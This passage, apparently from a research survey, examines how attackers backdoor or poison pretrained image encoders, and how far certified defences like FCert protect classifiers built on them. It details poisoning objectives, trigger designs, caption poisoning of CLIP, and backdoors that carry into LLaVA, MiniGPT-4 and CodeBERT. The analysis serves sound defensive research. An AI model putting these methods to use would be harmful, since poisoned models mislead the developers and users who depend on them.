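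Stray triggers in the test set would do little to expose the attack either. If ten of 10,000 test pictures showed a sign with a yellow square and the classifier got all ten wrong, certified accuracy would drop by at most 0.1 percentage points. A test set made up entirely of stop signs with yellow squares would give a certified accuracy of zero at every radius, because the classifier would mislabel every picture. The formula therefore handles the attack correctly, but the developer would have to know the trigger to build that test set. After deployment, new pictures arrive without labels, so the developer can't compute certified accuracy and has only the radius, which may be larger than usual on triggered pictures.

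Developers also use these scores to choose between encoders. If a poisoned encoder has slightly better features for the task than a clean one, it will get higher certified accuracy, and a developer who chooses by score will pick it.

### Why researchers assume a clean encoder

In their survey of earlier work, Ghitu and Wicker list attacks on pretraining data and attacks that edit a model's weights, but they confine their guarantee to the data used after pretraining. Wang and colleagues discuss compromised foundation models as a limitation of FCert and leave a certified method for them to future work. Any security proof covers a stated threat and has to leave others out, so a certificate that states its scope does not mislead a careful reader.

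Wang and colleagues also give reasons to expect the assumption to be true, or nearly true, in practice. They take the encoder to come from a "trusted party", such as OpenAI, Meta or Google, so that no malicious third party has manipulated its weights. They argue that known targeted attacks that poison pretraining data, including that of Carlini and Terzis, can move the feature vectors of only a few chosen inputs, whereas FCert's certified accuracy is measured over many test inputs. For example, if an attack moves the vectors of five images in a test set of 10,000 and no others, certified accuracy changes by at most 0.05 percentage points. They add that attacks that spoil an encoder for all inputs require the attacker to compromise the entire pretraining set, which is less realistic.

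This case also matters in practice, because a classifier can still be unsafe when the encoder beneath it is sound. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, asked whether an attacker could still do damage when the encoder is "fixed (and trustworthy)". Their attacker knows the encoder's weights, the training data and the training procedure, and adds poisoned images to a linear probe's training data. These are availability attacks, which aim to lower overall accuracy.

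In their strongest method, the attacker picks parameters for the linear classifier that perform badly, then computes poisoned examples whose gradient exactly cancels that of the clean examples at those parameters, so training settles there. Computing poisoned pictures directly in this way works very well, but the pictures look like noise and have values about 100 times larger than normal, which simple filtering would catch. When Lu and colleagues forced the pictures to stay close to real ones, most of the effect vanished. They then computed the harmful feature vectors first and altered ordinary pictures until the encoder gave them approximately those vectors.

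The attacks were tested on CIFAR-10, with 1,500 poisoned images added to the 50,000 clean ones. One encoder had been pretrained on CIFAR-10 and the other on ImageNet, a much larger dataset. The table gives the accuracy of the linear probe after training.

| Attack | Encoder from CIFAR-10 | Encoder from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7% | 93.0% |
| Direct, pictures may look like noise | 60.2% | 53.7% |
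| Direct, pictures stay close to real ones | 87.2% | 88.6% |
| Through feature vectors, tighter limit on changes | 83.4% | 71.5% |
| Through feature vectors, looser limit on changes | 77.2% | 59.6% |

The ImageNet encoder gave better accuracy without an attack but lost more accuracy under nearly every attack. Developers who download an encoder and adapt it to a new task are usually in this position. A filter might remove some of the poisoned pictures, though, because with the ImageNet encoder about a tenth of them had values outside the normal range.

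Poisoned fine-tuning data can also go after a single prediction. Wang and colleagues use an attack called feature collision, which Shafahi and colleagues published in 2018. The attacker takes a picture x_l that correctly carries the label l and looks for a small alteration δ that minimises

$$\| g(x_l + \delta) - g(x) \|_2 + \lambda \|\delta\|_2$$

The first term moves the altered picture's vector towards that of the victim x, the second keeps the alteration faint, and λ sets the balance between them. The altered picture still looks like an example of its label, l. A linear probe trained on it learns to assign l to vectors near g(x), so it gives the victim that label. Wang and colleagues show an example in which one such picture changes the victim's predicted label from "dog" to "cat". This attack relies on an untampered encoder, because the alteration only works if the developer's copy of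 g is the same as the published one the attacker used to compute it.

FCert resists this kind of attack up to a point, which in one test was about its mathematical limit. Wang and colleagues attacked it on a task with 15 bird species and 15 labelled photographs of each. FCert discarded the five smallest and five largest distances per class, so a certificate could cover at most five poisoned photographs in each class. Accuracy was 98.0% without poison, 94.0% with four poisoned photographs per class, 53.6% with six, and zero with eight, which is more than half of the class.

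Certificates are poorly suited to attacks as large as those of Lu and colleagues. A certificate against 1,500 inserted pictures would need about 3,000 voters, each trained on about 17 pictures, to agree almost perfectly.

### Where the reasons give out

A certificate can be true within its stated scope and still protect the wrong dataset. Wang and colleagues name medical diagnosis, biometric security and autonomous driving as reasons for wanting formal guarantees. An attacker on such a system can choose which dataset to tamper with, and in few-shot classification the fine-tuning data is the easiest for the developer to protect. Wang and colleagues concede that an attacker may be unable to reach a small set of pictures from a trusted source, and the reviewers who accepted their paper raised a similar doubt about how realistic the threat is. Inspecting the pictures may not reveal an attack,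 because feature collisions are hard to spot by eye. But a developer can take 25 photographs personally, which nobody could do for the 400 million pictures used to train CLIP.

If the weights come from an honest company and the file is the one the company released, then nobody has planted a backdoor by editing the weights. This rules out the attack of Jia and colleagues, which needs an untrusted source. But the company did not make the pretraining data, which in CLIP's case came from the public web, so an honest publisher can release a poisoned encoder without knowing it. In the same passage that introduces the trusted party, Wang and colleagues cite many studies in which an attacker compromises a foundation model through its pretraining data.

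The claim that poisoned pretraining data affects only a few inputs is about known attacks. If a developer assumes the backbone is clean because published attacks are weak, then any assurance they draw from the certificate also depends on that weakness.

The claim is also narrower than the findings of the paper it cites. Carlini and Terzis use the pretraining data to plant backdoors as well as targeted errors, and a backdoor can affect any picture that contains the trigger. In one of their poisoned models, pairs of pictures with the trigger had an average similarity of 0.78, against about 0.1 for pairs of ordinary pictures. The encoder had learned to put pictures with the trigger close together regardless of what else they showed. The attacker does not need to choose the victims before pretraining, because anyone who knows the trigger can add it years later, for example by putting a sticker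 on a sign. The number of affected inputs therefore depends on how often the trigger is used.

This reply has two limits. First, the triggers do not always work on the classifiers that certificates usually cover. Carlini and Terzis found that a linear probe could resist a backdoor that worked on the zero-shot classifier built on the same encoder, and they could not explain why. Second, the argument about averages is fair for users whose pictures never carry the trigger, since a backdoor that does not affect clean inputs does them no harm. But it does not help the driver at the junction with the sticker, because certified accuracy gives every test picture the same weight, while an attacker may care about only one stop sign.

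Wang and colleagues treat backdoors as a separate attack, because the attacker alters both the training data and the test input, and suggest combining FCert with certified defences against altered inputs. The combination would give a different guarantee from FCert's current one. Until developers have that guarantee, they have to justify the clean-backbone assumption for the particular encoder they use, and the published reasons for it cover only encoders and attacks in general.

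### What the certificate still proves

The certificate guarantees that, for a fixed input, training procedure and file of encoder weights, fine-tuning on any dataset within the certified radius of the developer's dataset produces the same label. This guarantee is the same whether the encoder is poisoned or clean. It does not establish that the label is correct, and it does not cover the same picture with a sticker added or the encoder that the publisher would have trained on slightly different data.

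The statement is useful even when the label is wrong. Suppose the developer finds that the classifier labeled a stop sign as a speed limit, and the certificate for that photograph has a radius of 49. If an attacker had made 49 or fewer changes to the fine-tuning data, the theorem guarantees that the classifier would have given the same label without them, so they cannot have caused the error. The remaining possible causes are a larger attack on that data, an ordinary mistake by the classifier, or the encoder.

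## Experiments in which the attacker alters the encoder's weights

The yellow square defeats the developer's certificate only if the downloaded encoder groups signs bearing the square with speed-limit signs. Several research groups have built encoders that do this. In each experiment, the researchers act as the attacker by changing the weights of a clean encoder. They then act as the developer by training a classifier on the altered encoder with clean data, and count how often the trigger works. These experiments can show that a classifier inherits the flaw and how much effort the attacker needs, but not how often such attacks happen outside the laboratory, because the researchers made every altered encoder themselves.

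The oldest of these attacks, which Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) call a latent backdoor in *Regula Sub-rosa*, used networks trained with labels. In their example, an attacker plants a trigger for Elon Musk, a certain tattoo, in a public face-recognition network that does not yet recognise him. The attacker alters the network so that a face with the tattoo and Musk's own face produce nearly the same output at an inner layer. The backdoor stays inactive until a company such as Tesla downloads the network, adds its own people as classes and retrains the last few layers. If the company keeps the layers up to that inner layer frozen, training the later layers to recognise Musk also makes them identify anyone with the tattoo as him. Yao and colleagues point out that the attacker, as the network's publisher, can also recommend which layers to freeze.

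With at most 50 pictures of the target class, the attack succeeded on 96.6% of handwritten digits and on every test picture of traffic signs, faces and irises. With a single picture, the average success rate fell to between 47% and 92%, depending on the task. The face classifier built on the poisoned network was 91.8% accurate, compared with 97.4% for one built on the clean network, a drop that a developer with both networks to compare might have noticed.

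### How BadEncoder changes an encoder

Yao and colleagues' attacker needs labelled pictures from a task like the developer's, both of the target class and of other classes. Jia and colleagues removed most of that requirement. BadEncoder starts from a clean encoder g, a set U of unlabelled pictures and, usually, one picture r of the target class, which they call the reference input. The attacker then trains a copy of the encoder, g′, to reduce

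$$L = -\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{x \in U} \mathrm{sim}\big(g'(x \oplus t),\, g'(r)\big) \;-\; \lambda_1\, \mathrm{sim}\big(g'(r),\, g(r)\big) \;-\; \frac{\lambda_2}{|U|}\sum_{x \in U} \mathrm{sim}\big(g'(x),\, g(x)\big)$$

where t is the trigger, sim is cosine similarity, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms. The first term pulls every picture with the trigger towards the reference picture. The middle term keeps the reference picture where the clean encoder put it, so that a classifier will still recognise it as, say, a speed-limit sign. Jia and colleagues call these two terms the effectiveness loss. The last term, the utility loss, keeps pictures without the trigger close to their old vectors, which preserves ordinary accuracy.

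Removing the loss terms one at a time tested whether the attack needs all three. On a test task with ten classes, the full method succeeded on 99.7% of triggered pictures. Without the middle term, this fell to 59%. Without the utility loss, it fell to 9% because the classifier no longer recognised the reference picture, and the classifier's accuracy dropped from 76% to 50%.

Clean labels do not protect the developer, because the attack depends on them. The reference picture lies in the region that the classifier correctly learns to call "speed limit", and every picture with the trigger lies next to it. If the match were exact, then

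$$h(g'(x \oplus t)) = h(g'(r))$$

would hold for every possible classifier h, whatever data the developer used to train it. In practice the two vectors are only very similar, so a few triggered pictures escape.

With voting, the wrong label on a triggered picture would therefore get the same votes and certified radius as the label of r, and voters that misclassify r would not help the attacker. Jia and colleagues found the same dependence in single classifiers when they used three pictures of trucks from the internet as reference inputs. One gave a success rate of 99.7%, another 11.6% and the last 0.2%, because the classifier did not recognise the last two as trucks. An attacker can reduce this risk by using several pictures, and with all three the success rate was 99%. Voters trained on small slices of data probably misclassify r more often than one classifier trained on all of it. Jia and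 colleagues did not test voting, so the size of the wrong label's lead on a real altered encoder is an inference.

### What the attack achieved

For most of their tests, Jia and colleagues trained their own encoders on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR. They then built small classifiers with two hidden layers for German traffic signs, SVHN (house numbers from Google Street View) and STL-10 (ten classes of animals and vehicles). They also altered CLIP's image encoder and an encoder that Google had trained on ImageNet. The trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner, covering about a tenth of each picture for the CIFAR-10 encoder and about a twentieth for the two larger encoders. The "clean" columns in the table show results for unaltered encoders.

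| Encoder | Task | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, altered | Trigger success, clean | Trigger success, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | 81.8% | 82.3% | 2.8% | 98.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 58.5% | 69.3% | 37.5% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 76.1% | 76.2% | 10.4% | 99.7% |
| Google, ImageNet | Traffic signs | 76.5% | 78.4% | 5.5% | 98.9% |
| Google, ImageNet | House numbers | 72.6% | 73.8% | 32.3% | 99.9% |
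| Google, ImageNet | STL-10 | 95.7% | 95.7% | 10.2% | 99.99% |
| CLIP | Traffic signs | 82.4% | 82.1% | 5.4% | 99.3% |
| CLIP | House numbers | 70.6% | 70.3% | 20.8% | 99.99% |
| CLIP | STL-10 | 97.1% | 96.7% | 10.0% | 99.8% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | Traffic signs | 29.8% | 29.8% | 2.0% | 99.8% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | House numbers | 11.7% | 11.2% | 53.6% | 100% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | STL-10 | 94.6% | 92.8% | 10.1% | 99.96% |

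Accuracy on clean pictures changed by less than one percentage point in most cases. The largest change was a gain of about ten points for house-number classifiers built on the altered CIFAR-10 encoder instead of the clean one. Jia and colleagues suspect that the extra training gave the encoder better features for this noisy dataset.

The zero-shot result on house numbers is weak evidence. An accuracy of 11.7% with ten classes is close to chance, and the classifier already gave the attacker's label to more than half of the triggered images before the attacker altered the encoder. The other zero-shot results are more informative because the attacker changed only the image encoder, not the text encoder.

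The attack needs little data compared with pretraining. OpenAI did not publish CLIP's pretraining data, so Jia and colleagues altered the encoder using the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, one eight-thousandth as many as OpenAI had used. The images need not resemble the pretraining data either. When the researchers altered the encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10 using 10,000 photographs of food, the attack succeeded on 93% of traffic signs and 85% of house numbers, compared with 98% for both when the images came from the pretraining set. The size of the square matters more. On the encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10, squares smaller than 10 by 10 pixels did not reach high success rates on traffic signs, though 3 by 3 was enough for an encoder trained on STL-10. Jia and colleagues also tested two backdoor detectors and a certified defence against patches, none of which gave useful protection.

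### How many classifiers one encoder can reach

In these experiments, the attacker had to choose both the task and the class in advance, because each target needed its own trigger and its own reference picture. The results therefore support a narrower claim than the one people often make, that every downstream classifier inherits the flaw in a poisoned encoder. Jia and colleagues attacked three classes of STL-10 at once, using a white, a green and a purple square in different positions as triggers, and succeeded on at least 99.7% of triggered pictures for each class. They also attacked three tasks at once, with one class in each, and succeeded on 93% of traffic signs and 100% of the pictures in the other two tasks. They did not try more than three classes or tasks on one encoder.

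For tasks that the attacker had not chosen, they measured only ordinary accuracy, which hardly changed. The trigger presumably affects those tasks too. A classifier for chest X-rays has no speed-limit class, so a triggered X-ray would land in a part of the feature space that has no particular meaning for that task, and the classifier would give it some label that the attacker did not pick. That label could still be a harmful error.

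Yao and colleagues suggest that an attacker need not know the task in advance. The attacker can plant a backdoor for a person or class that may become worth attacking months or years later, then wait for somebody to build a classifier that includes it. Any such classifier should inherit the backdoor if it keeps the right layers frozen. Yao and colleagues tested one target class at a time, so their results do not show how many such backdoors a single network can hold.

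### Triggers too faint to see

A white square in the corner of a picture is an easy trigger to spot. Attacks on ordinary classifiers had already used subtler triggers, such as slight warping or a photo filter, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* that these triggers worked much less well when used in BadEncoder.

Zhang and colleagues trace the attack's failure to pretraining, in which SimCLR and similar methods teach the encoder to ignore changes of colour. If a trigger is a mild change of colour, a perfectly trained encoder gives the triggered picture the same vector as the original, so it cannot also place the triggered picture beside the attacker's reference picture. They prove this for an idealised encoder and for triggers that belong to the set of alterations used in pretraining. Real encoders are imperfect, but they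 also tend to ignore changes that only resemble those alterations. In a test with the warping trigger, a network could barely tell warped pictures from copies altered as in pretraining.

Zhang and colleagues designed triggers that differ from the alterations used in pretraining but keep the picture close to the original. Their attack, INACTIVE, succeeded on an average of 99.09% of triggered pictures in tests covering five datasets and six pretraining methods. The triggered pictures scored 0.976 against the originals on a standard similarity scale where 1 means identical.

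The attacker has to know which alterations the encoder's publisher used during pretraining. A dishonest publisher knows this, but an outsider does only if the training recipe is public. Unlike a sticker, a faint pattern is probably hard to put on a real road sign in a form that survives distance, weather and the camera, so it is more useful to someone who can submit or alter image files.

### Encoders inside systems that describe pictures

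Like many classifiers, some systems that answer questions about pictures are built on frozen encoders. LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 each pass the output of a pretrained image encoder to a language model. LLaVA uses CLIP and MiniGPT-4 uses EVA, and their developers kept the encoder frozen while they trained the rest. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, altered those encoders so that any picture with a faint noise pattern gets nearly the same features as one picture of the attacker's choice. In one example, the pattern made LLaVA describe a photograph of a bus at a bus stop as a painting of the Mona Lisa in a museum.

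Making a language model describe a particular scene is harder than fooling a classifier. A classifier may use a feature vector of 512 numbers, and the attacker only needs the triggered picture to land somewhere in the target class. A language model receives a far more detailed encoder output, which can exceed 40,000 numbers.

Liu and Zhang counted an attack as successful if the caption mentioned the main subject of the attacker's picture. Across five sets of pictures, the attack succeeded on 100% of triggered pictures with CLIP in LLaVA and on 98% to 99% with EVA in MiniGPT-4. With unaltered encoders, the same kind of faint noise succeeded 25% of the time on average on CLIP and almost never on EVA, so most of the effect came from the altered weights. On clean pictures, LLaVA lost only 1.4 points on average across eight benchmarks. On triggered pictures, it correctly answered 54% of yes/no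 questions, which is close to guessing, and 15% of open-ended ones.

The altered CLIP encoder also worked without further changes in a version of LLaVA with a language model about twice the size, because both versions use the same image encoder. Altering the encoder took eight hours and 27 gigabytes of GPU memory, a tiny fraction of what pretraining requires.

Liu and Zhang also adapted BadEncoder to this setting. It did as well as their own method on EVA, but on CLIP it succeeded only 2.2% of the time and ruined LLaVA's answers about clean pictures. Jia and colleagues had earlier found that the latent backdoor succeeded at most 24% of the time, whereas Yao and colleagues, who introduced it, had reported 97% to 100%. Both teams making these comparisons were presenting a newer attack, and they tested the older one in a setting it was not designed for. A success rate near 100% may therefore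 not carry over to a different model or use.

### When the developer retrains the whole encoder

In all of these experiments the developer left the layers that carry the backdoor unchanged. Yao and colleagues tried four defences against their attack, and the only effective one was to let the developer's training change more of the layers, with some loss of accuracy. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) reports that retraining all the layers cut the attack's success from 99% to zero. Two recent attacks, however, target developers who use full fine-tuning.

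Encoders such as CodeBERT turn source code into vectors, and developers fine-tune them for software-engineering tasks. *Training on Clean Data but Getting Backdoored Models!* (2026) describes an attack on such encoders that survives fine-tuning on clean data. In tests on three popular pretrained models and three tasks, the average success rate was as high as 91.62%, and performance on ordinary inputs fell by 1.26%. The developer's data contain no poisoned examples, so defences that search for them there cannot detect the attack.

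Jin and colleagues built a backdoor that fine-tuning activates. They planted a working backdoor in the encoder, then trained the encoder to suppress it before release in a way that ordinary fine-tuning on clean data would reverse. A developer who tested the downloaded encoder would find little wrong, even if they knew the trigger.

Jin and colleagues' clearest result is on satellite pictures with 45 classes, where the attacker's target was "parking lot". With a network pretrained on ImageNet, the trigger succeeded on 0.01% of pictures before the developer's fine-tuning and 87% afterwards, while the fine-tuned classifier labelled 93% of clean pictures correctly. The 0.01% is hard to interpret because the network was right about only 2% of clean pictures before fine-tuning, roughly the level of guessing, so the trigger had no working classifier to mislead. With CLIP, the same attack's success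 rate rose from 6% to 60%. The older attacks they tested on the same task had success rates between 2% and 22% after fine-tuning.

The new attack does not outperform older ones on every dataset. On house numbers it reached a success rate of 54%, while two earlier attacks reached 52% and 54%. On microscope slides of lymph nodes, which the classifier sorts into tumour and no tumour, all three reached 97% to 98% with the ImageNet network. With only two classes, the usual success rate also overstates the attack's success, because many slides already belong to the target class. Jin and colleagues therefore report a stricter measure, which counts a picture only if it belongs to another class and the trigger changes its label to the target. On slides from a hospital that the developer's data did not include, an encoder based on Meta's DINOv2 scored 72% on the usual measure and 40% on the strict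 one.

Ghitu and Wicker's work with 500 adapters left open whether a backdoor in frozen weights survives adapter training. Jin and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter on one altered network, updating 2.5% of its parameters, and the trigger then succeeded 55% of the time. This was a single run on a small image network, so it is weak evidence about language models, but it suggests that developers cannot assume adapters will remove a flaw in the frozen weights.

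The attacker still has to guess the task. Jin and colleagues assume that the attacker knows roughly what the developer will build and can collect a small set of similar pictures, though the sets do not have to match exactly. An encoder that they altered with one collection of satellite pictures kept its backdoor when the developer fine-tuned it on a visibly different collection, with 87% success on the strict measure for the ImageNet network. But when they planted a backdoor with photographs of house numbers and the developer fine-tuned on handwritten digits, success fell from 45% to 0.04%, even though the ten classes were the same. They prove that the backdoor will carry over if the developer's training stays close enough to the training that the attacker simulated, but they cannot explain exactly why fine-tuning revives it.

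The attack also failed completely when the developer's data included all the pictures that the attacker had poisoned, with correct labels and no trigger. With a quarter or half of them, the result varied widely from run to run. Most of the defences that Jin and colleagues tried either missed the backdoor or suppressed it only until the next round of clean fine-tuning. The exception was CLIP-Inspector, a tool made for CLIP, which flagged all five of their altered CLIP models and cut the trigger's success rate to 2% while keeping accuracy at 95%.

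## Experiments in which the attacker only adds data to the pretraining set

In BadEncoder, the attacker can train the encoder directly. An attacker who only posts pictures on the web has to poison the encoder with a few examples, while someone else chooses the network, the training method and nearly all of the data.

### Poisoned captions

Carlini and Terzis attacked encoders of CLIP's type, which learn from pictures with captions. Suppose the attacker wants one photograph of a stop sign, x′, to come out as a speed limit. The attacker publishes the photograph many times, each time with a different caption about speed limits. The poisoned pairs are

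$$P = \{(x', c) : c \in C\}$$

where C is the list of captions. Software that removes duplicate pictures does not stop this, since the attacker can add a little noise to each copy and swap some words in the captions.

The captions have to differ for another reason as well. In ordinary supervised training the label is fixed, so the network can fit a mislabelled picture only by changing how it processes the picture. CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together, so it can match a picture of a stop sign to the caption "a speed limit sign by the road" by moving the picture's vector, the caption's vector or both. If only the caption's vector moves, the image encoder still places the stop sign among stop signs and the attack fails. With 100 different captions, the text encoder would have to move 100 vectors, while the image encoder would have to move only one. Carlini and Terzis expected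 training to make the simpler change and move the picture's vector.

They found captions in two ways. First, they searched the training data for captions containing the name of the target class. This turns up some misleading captions, such as one about a basketball hoop on the side of a house for the class "basketball". Second, they used the 80 sentence templates from which CLIP builds its zero-shot classifiers, which assumes that the attacker knows them.

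The main experiment used two collections of captioned web images, Conceptual Captions with 3 million pairs and a subset of YFCC with 15 million. Each run took a random photograph and a random wrong class from ImageNet's 1,000, added between 1 and 512 poisoned pairs to the data, and trained a CLIP model from scratch. Across 32 models, three poisoned pairs among 3 million made the zero-shot classifier give the photograph the attacker's label 40% of the time. Fifteen pairs among 15 million succeeded 20% of the time. With 32 models, each figure has a standard error of seven to nine percentage points, but even the lower one is far above the one-in-a-thousand rate of random guessing. An earlier attack by Carlini on semi-supervised learning, which trains on a mixture of labelled and unlabelled data, had to poison 0.1% of the data, a rate about 1,000 times higher.

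They also trained linear probes on each model, using 50,000 labelled ImageNet images. The attack worked on the probe whenever it worked on the zero-shot classifier, and only then. A probe doesn't use the text encoder, so its errors are good evidence that the attack had changed the image encoder, as the attacker intended.

### Backdoors through captions

For a backdoor, the attacker pastes the trigger onto many different pictures and gives each a caption about the target class. Carlini and Terzis used a checkerboard of 16 by 16 pixels, about half a percent of the picture's area. Each model could have only one backdoor, so they trained 32 models for each poisoning rate, and three rates took about 10,000 hours of GPU time. With 300 of the 3 million pairs (0.01%) poisoned, the backdoor worked on the zero-shot classifier about half the time. The model that gave triggered pictures an average similarity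 of 0.78 was trained at this poisoning rate.

Success rates were too expensive to measure for every variation, so for the rest of their experiments they measured how tightly an encoder groups pictures that carry the trigger. They called the measure the backdoor z-score:

$$z = \frac{\text{mean similarity of triggered pairs} - \text{mean similarity of natural pairs}}{\text{standard deviation for natural pairs}}$$

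The value for the 0.78 model is about 5. Eight models per setting were enough for a stable average. In a separate test, pairs of pictures with more similar vectors were more likely to share a label.

With 75 poisoned pairs, a 2 by 2 trigger had no effect, a 4 by 4 trigger began to work, and making it larger than 16 by 16 brought no clear gain. The better position for the trigger depended on the number of poisoned pairs. With 75 pairs, a trigger that was always in the upper left corner gave a score of 2.5, and one at random positions gave nearly zero. Above about 300 pairs, random positions gave a much stronger backdoor that also worked wherever the trigger appeared later. This kind of backdoor is more useful for the yellow square on a stop sign, because a car's camera will not always capture the sign in the same part of the frame.

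### When the linear probe does not inherit the flaw

In the backdoor experiments, a linear probe could now resist a backdoor that worked on the zero-shot classifier. Not every classifier built on a poisoned encoder is therefore compromised. Linear probes are also among the classifiers that developers would most want to certify.

Carlini and Terzis left the reason open, but a later experiment suggests part of it. In *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) reran the caption attack on 500,000 pairs from Conceptual Captions, with 500 poisoned pairs, and tested it on linear classifiers for 100 ImageNet classes. They compared it with their own attack, CorruptEncoder. (This is not the group behind the INACTIVE triggers.)

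| Target class | No attack | Carlini and Terzis's attack | CorruptEncoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street sign | 1% | 94% | 97.7% |
| Ski mask | 1.4% | 96% | 96.6% |
| Rottweiler | 1.7% | 0% | 57% |
| Komondor (a dog) | 0.3% | 0% | 60.9% |
| Lorikeet (a parrot) | 1.9% | 0.1% | 89% |

The original attack worked almost every time or not at all, depending on the class. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how often the class appears in the pretraining data. The poisoned captions tie the trigger to the word "Rottweiler". If few clean pairs show a Rottweiler with that word in the caption, the encoder has not learned to place photographs of Rottweilers near the word. A linear classifier recognizes the class by vectors like those of the photographs, so it does not assign the class to a triggered image whose vector is close only to the word's. A zero-shot classifier would still be fooled, because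 it compares images with a sentence naming the class.

CorruptEncoder closes the gap by using only half of its poisoned pairs for the trigger. The other half show a real object of the target class with a caption that names it, so that the embeddings of the word and the photographs move together. The gain on the three rare classes fits the explanation, but the explanation can't be complete. In Carlini and Terzis's targeted attacks, which also worked through words and used random ImageNet classes, the probe and the zero-shot classifier always failed together.

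If the explanation is right, the flaw affects a linear probe mainly for classes that are often named in web captions. Stop signs would be at risk, since "street sign" was one of the easy targets. Of the two certificates for few-shot classification, LeFCert may be more exposed than FCert to a backdoor that links its trigger only to a word, because LeFCert's score includes the match with a text description. This is an inference from how the two scores work, and it would take an experiment to confirm it.

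### Pretraining on pictures alone

SimCLR and similar methods use no captions, so the attacker has no words to attach to a trigger. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) instead made the trigger appear together with one class. They pasted a 50 by 50 pixel square at random places on half of the pictures of that class, say Rottweilers, which poisoned about 650 pictures, or 0.5% of a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They pretrained encoders with three methods that match two altered views of each picture (MoCo v2, BYOL and MSF), trained linear classifiers on a small clean labelled set, and counted how many pictures with the trigger the classifiers labelled as Rottweilers.

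Averaged over ten target classes, the false-positive counts on a test set of 5,000 images were 461 for MoCo v2, 1,442 for BYOL and 830 for MSF. These are success rates of roughly 9%, 29% and 17%, compared with well under 1% for clean encoders. The counts varied widely between classes. BYOL produced 3,682 false positives for gas mask but 289 for vacuum cleaner. With MoCo v2, poisoning 1% of the data raised the average count to 1,683, while poisoning 0.05%, or about 65 images, had almost no effect.

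The attack had little effect on two older pretraining methods, Jigsaw and RotNet, which train the network to rearrange pieces of a picture or guess how far it has been rotated. But those encoders reached only about 20% accuracy, against 50% to 60% for the others. The attack also had little effect on a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of a picture. Saha and colleagues had to fine-tune that whole network on the labelled data, so they could not tell whether the pretraining method or the fine-tuning had weakened the backdoor.

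### Why the cropping matters

The two views of a picture come mainly from random crops, so the encoder can learn from a trigger only if the crops keep it. If we assume for simplicity that crops are 16 by 16 pixels, a 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 picture has 17 × 17 = 289 possible crops. A 5 by 5 trigger in the middle lies wholly inside 144 of them, about half, while one in the bottom right corner lies wholly inside only one. Both views will therefore show the whole central trigger about a quarter of the time and the whole corner trigger almost never.

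Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, saw this effect when they reran Saha and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the pictures poisoned. With the trigger at random positions, the attack succeeded on 33% to 53% of pictures, depending on the pretraining method. With the trigger fixed in the lower right corner, it succeeded on about 11%, compared with 10% expected by chance. Pairing pictures with captions avoids much of this difficulty, because captions aren't cropped and the trigger has to survive in only one crop. This is why Carlini and Terzis's fixed corner trigger worked.

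Li and colleagues therefore designed a trigger that cropping cannot remove. Their attack, CTRL, converts a picture's colour channels into frequencies, strengthens two of those frequencies, and converts the result back. This leaves a faint ripple across the whole picture, so any crop contains some of it. The attacker adds the ripple to pictures of the target class and publishes them.

They explain the effect with a simplified model of the encoder f. Suppose that adding a trigger r to a picture x mixes their vectors, so that the result is (1 − α)f(x) + αf(r), where α is the trigger's share of the mixture. Pretraining raises the similarity between two views of this picture. If a plus sign marks the second view, that similarity is

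$$(1-\alpha)^2 f(x)^{\top} f(x^+) + \alpha^2 f(r)^{\top} f(r^+) + \alpha(1-\alpha)\left[f(x)^{\top} f(r^+) + f(r)^{\top} f(x^+)\right]$$

The first term matches the picture with itself and the second matches the trigger with itself. The third grows as the trigger's vector gets closer to the picture's. For example, if every picture with the ripple shows a truck, training gradually moves the ripple's vector towards those of trucks, without using any labels.

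The model also implies that a trigger can be too strong. Li and colleagues prove that the average similarity between a triggered picture and pictures of the target class is at least α − ε/(2(1 − α)), where ε is a small number that depends on how well the encoder has trained. With ε at 0.1, this lower limit is 0.4 when α is 0.5, peaks at about 0.55 when α is near 0.78, and is below zero when α is 0.95, because the trigger then masks the truck. When they used the same trigger strength in the poisoned pictures and at test time, the attack's success rose to 100% and then fell to zero as the strength increased.

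At a poisoning rate of 1%, CTRL succeeded on 62% to 85% of triggered images on CIFAR-10 and on 20% to 39% with 100 ImageNet classes. The paper's abstract reports at least 99%, but that result is for CIFAR-10 with a trigger five times as strong at test time as in the poisoned data. An attacker who submits image files can strengthen the trigger this way, though it makes the attack somewhat less stealthy.

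Li and colleagues also measured how a trigger affects a task the attacker did not choose, which Jia and colleagues had not done. They poisoned an encoder during pretraining on CIFAR-100, then trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on its features. The classifier labelled 55.7% of clean pictures correctly but only 20.5% of pictures with the trigger. When the new task lacked the attacker's target class, classifiers tended to mistake pictures with the trigger for similar classes. For example, a trigger for "truck" produced the labels bus, pickup truck and train. A poisoned encoder can therefore harm classifiers for tasks the attacker does not know about, though they will not always give the label the attacker wanted.

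### Using the crops

Other attacks exploit random cropping. In *PoisonedEncoder*, Liu, Jia and Gong (2022) wanted one chosen picture, with no trigger, to get the wrong label. They formulate the problem as two nested optimisations. The publisher's training finds the encoder that best fits the poisoned data, and the attacker chooses the poison so that this encoder gives the chosen picture a vector close to those of the target class. Solving this directly would require the publisher's data and training method, so the attacker instead joins the stop-sign photograph to a picture of a speed-limit sign, side by side or one above the other, and publishes the result as a single picture. When one random crop lands on the stop sign and the other on the speed-limit sign, training pulls their vectors together.

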